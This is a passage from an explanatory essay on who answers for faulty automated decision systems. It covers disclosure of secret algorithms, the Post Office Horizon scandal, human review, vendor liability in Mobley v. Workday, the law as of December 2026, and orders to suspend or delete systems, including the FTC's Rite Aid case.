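The case for secrecy is stronger than critics sometimes allow. A supplier may have spent years building a model, and it cannot recover a trade secret once a competitor has it. If selling to the government meant publishing the product, some firms would not sell to it and others would charge more. Disclosure can also make a system easier to cheat or attack. Fraudsters who know that an agency investigates claims above £5,000 will claim £4,900, and source code may show attackers how to reach personal data. Most claimants could not use the code, which fits the Court of Justice's view that providing an algorithm does not explain a decision.

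Two disputes tested these arguments.

In Idaho, the state health department used a statistical formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home. When the department cut many of the budgets, families asked why, and it said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of about 4,000 people in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

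The secret formula turned out to be largely a spreadsheet. Its makers had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps, and built it on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. The state had argued that people could appeal, but its notices did not explain the cuts well enough for anyone to appeal properly. Without access to the formula, each family could only have argued that its own budget was too small.

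Spain's dispute concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, had found that the program refused some people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered disclosure. It reasoned that the state had no commercial interest to protect in a program that applied public rules to its own citizens, and that outside scrutiny could improve security by exposing weaknesses.

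BOSCO's code mattered because the legal rules were already public, but people couldn't check whether the program followed them. There is also little reason here to fear that people will game the system, since a household that changes its circumstances to meet the legal conditions for a discount is entitled to it.

Neither case settles what happens with a private lender or a fraud detection system, where there is more reason for secrecy. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system was a third party's intellectual property. A court can let the claimant's expert inspect the software under a duty of confidence. This seems a better compromise than showing it only to a judge, who may not know what to look for, but someone has to pay the expert. A public agency can avoid much of the secrecy problem by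 insisting on a right to disclose in its contract with the supplier.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The worst case of computer evidence going unchallenged involved Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced the software, supplied by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Its faults made money seem to be missing. The Post Office held subpostmasters liable for the apparent losses, and many paid from their own savings.

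According to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, more than 900 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

A 1984 law required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

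Subpostmasters had almost no way to find such evidence. They could not see Fujitsu's fault records, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, represented himself in the High Court against a claim for about £26,000. He lost in 2007 and faced a bill of about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs. Seema Misra's lawyers did have an expert, and they repeatedly asked for wider records of Horizon's faults but did not get what they needed. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

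It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known instance of anyone quoting it in a subpostmaster's case. The presumption may have had an indirect effect, by making judges and lawyers feel that a computer record needed no defence. But repealing it would not by itself have given Misra the fault records.

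People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a computer that usually works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches do their accounts every week and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets of accounts. That makes 52 false shortfalls in 520,000 sets of accounts a year. If theft causes another 50, the software is responsible for about half of all shortfalls, even though it is right 99.99% of the time. A jury that hears only that the system is highly reliable therefore has little evidence about whether the defendant stole anything.

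In 2013 one of the Post Office's own barristers advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence at trials had known about bugs and failed to disclose them. The Post Office did not tell the people it had already convicted.

The subpostmasters finally got the evidence by suing together. A group of 555, led by Alan Bates, found outside funding for a High Court case and obtained thousands of Fujitsu's internal fault records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. Lord Beamish, a peer and longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*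 (2026).

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

At that pace the courts would have taken many years to clear everyone, and some people were too old, ill or distrustful to appeal. After a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May. It quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, and Scotland passed its own version. The Act almost certainly cleared a few people who had stolen, and it set an awkward precedent by having Parliament overturn court verdicts. The government accepted both drawbacks because the evidence needed to separate the guilty from the innocent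 was often missing or worthless.

The Act left some people out. The Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and its review of those cases was behind schedule in July 2026, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026). The Act also did not cover convictions based on Capture, a faulty program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, and that the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. By mid-November a third Capture conviction had reached the appeal court, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. At the end of November, police said their investigation into Horizon was focusing on 15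 suspects.

Compensation is also unfinished. By October 2025, more than 9,000 claimants had received over £1.2 billion in total (BBC, *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice*). In June 2026, a committee of MPs urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in the main scheme for shortfalls by the end of the year and called on Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026).

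Reform of the presumption has been even slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers involved, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft dealt with hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, a narrower subject than the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay.

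### Who should carry the burden of proof

The practical argument for presuming that computers work is that so much evidence comes from software, including phone records, bank statements, breath tests and security camera time stamps. If prosecutors had to prove that each device worked, trials would take longer and guilty people might go free over a missing certificate. In May, the rule committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement. The old law was not a great safeguard either, because a witness could honestly say that a computer seemed to be working without knowing about a hidden bug.

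Other countries seem to manage with stricter rules. According to a letter from the minister, which Lord Arbuthnot described in the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. In the United States, Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) have included a rule on machine-generated evidence since March.

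The argument for putting the burden on the organisation is that it holds the evidence. It can search its own fault records far more easily than a defendant can guess at the faults. The burden also gives it a reason to keep good logs, whereas under the presumption an organisation with no record of its faults is safer than one with a thorough record. A further reason in criminal trials is that the prosecution is supposed to prove every part of its case. Outside the criminal courts, Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how tempting it is for an agency to make people disprove a computer's figures.

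Chakrabarti's amendment proposed a compromise. A court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would not affect most phone records and bank statements.

A split burden along these lines seems right, and it could work in benefits and credit cases as well as criminal cases. The person affected would give a reason to doubt the result, based on facts she could reasonably know. The organisation would then have to show that the system had worked correctly in her case, and it would lose if it had not kept the records to do so. This is harsh on small organisations that rent their software, but they can require the supplier to keep the logs.

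The difficulty is how much doubt a defendant must raise. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could make a case without proper access to the system. Most subpostmasters could say only that they had not taken the money and did not know where it had gone. If the law had required them to identify a bug, they would still have lost. Complaints from other branches would have supported them, but the Post Office held those complaints and told many callers that nobody else was having problems. An organisation should therefore have to disclose known faults and similar complaints before the defendant or claimant has to explain what went wrong.

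## Deciding who must answer, and under which law

Proving that a decision was wrong does not settle who must answer for it, because several firms and officials usually contributed to it, and each can plausibly blame another.

### How blame moves along the chain

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a watch theft he had nothing to do with. Facial recognition software had matched a dim still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of him.

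The shop supplied the video, which had not been recorded for use with a matching program. Three companies produced the software, and all three blamed the police for misusing it. The state police ran the search and marked the result as a lead, not grounds for arrest. The detective relied on a photo line-up shown to a witness who had only watched the same video. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

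Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective. They had chosen to use software in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although it was known to have low accuracy on Black faces. The chief admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. In one of her examples, the Air France crash of 2009, much of the blame fell on the pilots after the autopilot disconnected and left them to handle a confusing situation with little practice at flying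 by hand at high altitude.

The detective still bears some of the blame, because he could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. But punishing him leaves the next detective with the same software and the same habits. Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the companies. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to stop arresting people based on a match alone.

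A sensible first step is to find out who controlled the part that failed. In the Child Benefit scheme, the failed part was the payroll check, which HMRC controlled and had dropped, so it could not fairly blame the airlines, the Home Office or the temporary staff who sent the letters.

### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the organisation relies on a contract or the person's agreement, it must also let the person give their side, have a human intervene and contest the result.

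For European regulators, having an employee click "approve" is not enough to avoid Article 22. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam court found in 2023 that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing some drivers. But outsiders can rarely see how long an employee spent on a file.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight, and 20 of them restrict only decisions that are solely automated. He points out that these rules do not cover many of the most controversial public systems, such as those in criminal courts and child protection, because an official already makes the final decision.

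Credit scoring exposed another gap. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

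The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. SCHUFA could no longer avoid Article 22 by arguing that the lender made the decision. The ruling also helped CK, the Austrian phone customer, to demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though that company had not decided whether to give her a contract.

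It is unclear how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies on the score, but one that refuses 60 after looking at their income might not. The same reasoning could also apply outside credit, to a firm that scores job applicants or benefit claims for somebody else.

Britain loosened its rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. A lender in Munich needs one of the three exceptions to refuse loans automatically, while a lender in Manchester generally does not unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The Manchester lender must still tell the applicant about the decision, hear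 her side, provide a human reviewer if she asks and let her contest the result. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

The British change makes things simpler for lenders, and the remaining safeguards are useful. But it replaces a limit that protected everyone with rights that each person has to exercise, and most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it.

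### Whether a human reviewer makes a difference

The evidence in Green's review suggests that having a human make the final decision is usually weak protection, though agencies and companies often cite it to defend a system. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining how the software reached its answer did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong answers more.

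People who overrule software often make decisions worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite risk-score recommendations to release them. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Some regulators reasonably treat a very low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, but a higher rate is little evidence of careful review. Suppose that software refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 180 of the refusals. If 160 of her reversals are right and 20 are wrong, 60 errors remain, made up of 40 she missed and 20 she introduced. If she picks the 180 at random, she will correct about 36 errors and introduce about 144, leaving about 308. Her override rate is 18% in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to recheck a sample of her files.

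The case for human review is much stronger when the reviewer knows something that the software does not. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program that scores the risk to children when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a fault made it show staff some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. HMRC's payroll check worked for a similar reason.

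A judge reviewing a prediction of reoffending has much less evidence to check it against than someone reviewing a factual mistake. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions of this kind, so his pessimism about human review seems right for predictions and excessive for factual mistakes. Human review has a purpose besides accuracy. Australian officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling her payments, and a more accurate program would not have done that for them.

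Green's evidence predates the current generation of AI. Better software may make the reviewer's job harder, because people struggle to stay alert for rare mistakes.

Some arrangements make review more likely to work. The reviewer should see evidence from outside the software and form a provisional view before she sees the software's answer, which Green reports can improve results. She also needs time and the freedom to disagree. A reviewer who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and reviewers will soon reverse fewer decisions if their manager questions every reversal.

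The reviewer also has to receive the right cases. Many organisations plan to send humans only the outputs with low confidence scores. Yorke tested such a rule in her experiment with parliamentary questions, flagging every label with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels, depending on the configuration. Where it flagged 0.9%, only 68.7% of the remaining labels matched the human coders' labels, so a reviewer would never have seen most of the likely mistakes. Yorke's method of extracting the score was unreliable for that configuration, but an agency could easily make the same error without noticing.

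Green would require an agency to show that its planned form of review works before it adopts a system, and then to obtain public approval. Public approval of every system would be slow, and few people would take part for the minor ones. Requiring evidence that review works is more practical. It would also make it harder for senior officials to blame a reviewer later, because they would have signed a document explaining why they expected her to catch the errors.

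### Suing the software vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American firm. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

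American employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Mobley was not applying for a job at Workday. But these laws also cover an employer's "agent". Mobley argued that companies had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. Lin allowed this theory to proceed because Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria. A company that only stored the applications in a database would probably not be liable.

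One objection is that an agent works under someone else's control, while employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang replies that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, and that it has this right because it can switch off features, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract. This seems sound, since a company that hires a recruitment agency does not observe every interview either. But no appeals court has ruled on the theory in this case.

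The federal government has become less willing to pursue such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws, had backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In January 2025 the Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that Mobley's theory survives because it rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary law of agency, not on the Commission's guidance. If so, the change mainly leaves enforcement to private lawsuits.

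In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday says that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but their rulings do not bind a court in California. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

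More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that:

- employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject;
- each employer chose which features to switch on and how to configure them;
- there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined;
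- applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument is weak as Bot Mutiny describes it. Most job applications fail everywhere. If a fair process hires two of every 100 applicants and a biased one hires one, nearly all applicants are rejected in both cases, even though the bias has halved their chances. The court would need to compare success rates. Workday also says that the data contain no ages and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, which is a serious problem for an age claim.

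The argument about missing scores is stronger, although applicants could not know whether an employer had switched on a feature. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, people would have to bring the age claim individually, and few could afford to. If Mobley eventually wins, applicants will be able to sue the vendor as well as employers, who will remain liable for their own hiring.

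### The law in December 2026

| Law | Who is liable | Who can act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, and sometimes the one that supplies the score | The person affected, by complaint or lawsuit; data protection authorities | In force |
| UK replacement for Article 22 | The organisation that decides | The person affected, by complaint or lawsuit; the UK regulator | In force since February 2026 |
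| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers, each for their own duties | Anyone can complain; authorities enforce | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Manufacturers, including software developers; sometimes importers and others | People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data | For products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
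| US federal employment discrimination law | Employers, and possibly vendors as their agents | Applicants and employees; the federal commission | In force; vendor liability undecided |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Developers and deployers | The state attorney general only | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses that use the technology | The state privacy agency and attorney general | Main duties from 1 January 2027 |
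| California's employment discrimination rules | Employers and their agents | Applicants and employees; the state civil rights agency | In force since October 2025 |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Yorke notes that a public body that builds its own classifier on a purchased model can be both. It then has no outside provider to blame for the classifier.

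A deployer can also become a provider by accident. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the employer information and technical access. But according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, this obligation does not apply if the developer expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

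For most uses in this area, such as hiring and public benefits, providers assess their own compliance. Deployers must give human reviewers the necessary training, authority and support, and must suspend use of a system that presents certain risks. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The complaint can prompt an investigation, but the Act does not entitle the person to damages or a new decision. The Act also lets each country decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

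The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028.

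Articles 85 and 86 are not in the postponed chapter, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until the rules on classification apply. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

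The revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. This would help someone injured by faulty medical software, but it does very little for someone who loses a benefit, a loan or a job, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so a person who became seriously ill after a wrong decision might have a claim, but she would still have to link the illness to the defect.

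In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled some of this gap. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the EU still depend on data protection law, discrimination law and each country's ordinary negligence rules, and they face further obstacles where public bodies have immunity.

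Colorado has also retreated from its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law lets a person who receives an adverse decision correct false data and ask for meaningful human review. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the person cannot sue under the law and that many of the likely users are exempt.

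Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Until 2030, the office must first allow 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). A company may therefore face no penalty for a one-off wrong refusal.

Vendors and their customers often use contracts to make the other side cover any legal costs. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* describes a provision in the Colorado law that voids such clauses when they would shield a party from the costs of its own discrimination. This helps small employers with no bargaining power the most.

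California has two sets of rules. Its privacy rules require businesses to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, and generally to let people opt out or appeal to a human. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Human review counts as involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is much better than checking only whether a human approved the output, but individuals cannot sue a business that fails it.

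They can sue under the state's employment discrimination law, whose rules now say that an "agent" can include a firm that screens applicants for an employer. That definition closely matches Mobley's theory. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead against Workday because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

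Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has since October barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. A defendant in either state can still argue that somebody else was at fault, or that its software did not cause the harm.

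## Ordering a system stopped, changed or deleted

Once an oversight body knows who controls a faulty system, it has to decide what to order. The options range from adding a human check to deleting the software, and the strongest order is often not the best.

### The available orders

| Order | Main powers behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add human review | GDPR, Article 58; US consent orders | The reviewer may approve everything |
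| Repair and retest | GDPR, Article 58; AI Act; court orders | The organisation may pick an easy test |
| Suspend | GDPR, Article 58; court injunctions; the deployer's own duty under Article 26(5) of the AI Act | Cases pile up if nothing replaces the system |
| Ban for a term | US consent orders; GDPR, Article 58 | The organisation may switch to something similar |
| Withdraw from the market | AI Act | Existing customers may keep using the system |
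| Delete the model | US consent orders; GDPR, Article 58, in some cases | Copies survive, and evidence may not |

Article 58 lets data protection authorities reprimand an organisation, order it to comply by a deadline, restrict or ban its use of personal data, and order it to erase data. They can act without waiting for a lawsuit, but they have to find a breach of data protection law. A benefits formula that conflicts with the benefits statute is usually a matter for the courts.

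Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act can require the company to fix it, withdraw it or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so the authority must order a recall if it wants employers to stop using a hiring tool they already have.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system, without waiting for an order, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider and the authority. For uses such as hiring, this duty starts in December 2027. But a deployer that never measures the system's errors may never have a reason to suspend it.

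A court can issue an injunction, sometimes before the trial, or cancel the rule the system depends on. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have been able to delay such a cancellation to give an agency time to arrange an alternative. An American consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting wrongdoing. It avoids a long trial, but its terms depend on how hard the agency is willing to bargain.

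The mild orders need the most careful drafting. An order to "send uncertain cases to a human" doesn't settle how many cases a human will review, since Yorke's experiment showed that the same threshold can flag very few or a great many. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they leave important choices about tests and pass marks to providers and public bodies. An order to repair and retest should therefore name the test and the pass mark so that the organisation doesn't choose them itself.

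### Suspending a system or repairing it while it runs

Suspending a system prevents further errors, but people also lose the benefit of its correct decisions. The regulator has to compare the harm of continued errors with the harm of having no system.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software approves 8,000, all correctly, and refuses 2,000, of which 500 deserved approval. Repairing the software will take three months. Claimants who are wrongly refused wait an extra six months on average for their money. Staff could decide the claims by hand without mistakes, but each decision would take a month longer.

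| Choice | Eligible people delayed over three months | Delay for each | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the software running during the repair | 1,500 | 6 months | 9,000 months |
| Suspend it completely | 25,500 | 1 month | 25,500 months |
| Let it approve claims, but have staff decide the rest | 1,500 | 1 month | 1,500 months |

Complete suspension looks worst here because it delays 17 times as many eligible people as the faulty software does. But the same ratio means that suspension becomes better than carrying on if wrong refusals last more than 17 months. Many would, since most people never appeal and agencies can take years to admit a fault, as happened with Robodebt. The totals also count six months without money for one person the same as one month for each of six people, although the first is much more likely to end in eviction.

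The third option is the best of these, and regulators should look for it more often. It works when the harmful errors all go in one direction and staff can handle the smaller number of cases.

The case for suspension is stronger when a system accuses people or takes something away from them. If HMRC had suspended its travel-data scheme, families would have kept their Child Benefit and the state would have overpaid some people who had left the country. Suspension should be the default for such systems, and the organisation should have to show why it cannot manage without them.

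### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid was an American pharmacy chain with about 2,000 stores. From 2012 to 2020, it used facial recognition in hundreds of them to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

Employees added photos of suspects to a watchlist, which grew to tens of thousands of entries. Software compared customers' faces, captured on camera, with the list. When the similarity score passed a threshold, the software sent both pictures and an instruction to an employee's phone. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alert normally omitted the score, so the employee could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

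In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Many of the photos were blurry or badly lit. One photo set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from Los Angeles to New York. Another, which employees in the Bronx added in May 2020, had set off more than 1,000 by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of those alerts, and each time it was a bad match.

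Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial recognition match. They called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with a photo of, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not.

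The share of all alerts that were wrong is unknown. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before introducing it, during the pilot or afterwards, and staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts in the months the FTC examined. In its contract, the first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

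Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement published by The Record, it described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating. The order therefore prevented Rite Aid from bringing back such a system rather than switching off a running one.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies or online stores for five years, whether directly or through another company. Rite Aid could use other biometric surveillance of customers, such as software that recognises people by their voice or walk, only if it first set up a monitoring programme. It would have to test each system under realistic conditions before launch and every year afterwards, measure errors by race, sex, age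 and disability, and stop using any system it could not show to be accurate. The same conditions would apply to facial recognition after the ban ended.

Rite Aid would also have to review its watchlist at least once a month and remove any photo linked to two or more false matches. The Bronx photo could still have set off several hundred alerts before its first monthly review. Removing a photo immediately after its second false match would have been better, and fairly easy to program. Either rule depends on staff recording false matches, which the order also required.

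The ban would have run until 2029, but Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban was probably most useful as a warning to other retailers.

### Why deletion is hard to verify

Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos it had used for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It had to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

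The FTC first ordered a company to delete a model in 2019. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, reasoned that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from algorithms they develop with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). In December 2024, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities took the view that these authorities can order a company to erase a whole model if milder measures would not be enough.

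*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes between deleting a model because of how a company built it and deleting one because its use causes harm, and argues that deletion is often the wrong remedy. The Rite Aid case had elements of both. Deleting the watchlist made sense because each bad photo would have kept producing false matches. But an agency can usually correct a wrong formula or a badly chosen threshold without deleting the model.

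Deletion can hurt the people it is supposed to help, since they may need the model to prove that a past decision was wrong. A regulator should have an independent body keep a sealed copy until the organisation has reviewed its old decisions and the courts have dealt with any claims.

Confirming that a model is gone is also very difficult. An inspector can check that a company has removed a file from one server, but not that nobody has a copy elsewhere. Reuse makes this harder, because developers often build a new model by adjusting an old one or training it on the old one's outputs. The new model then keeps some of what the old one learned, even though it has a different name and contains none of the original photos. Researchers can sometimes show that a model learned from a particular photo, but failing to show this is only weak evidence that it didn't.

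Rite Aid had to tell other companies that had received the images or models to delete them, ask for written confirmation and pass any replies to the FTC. If a company did not reply, the record would not show whether it had deleted them. The requirement did not cover government bodies, so a police force could keep photos it had received.

Data can circulate for years before it is deleted. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid breached its own privacy policy by giving about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*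 (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check which models those were, or whether anyone had built on them in the intervening 12 years.

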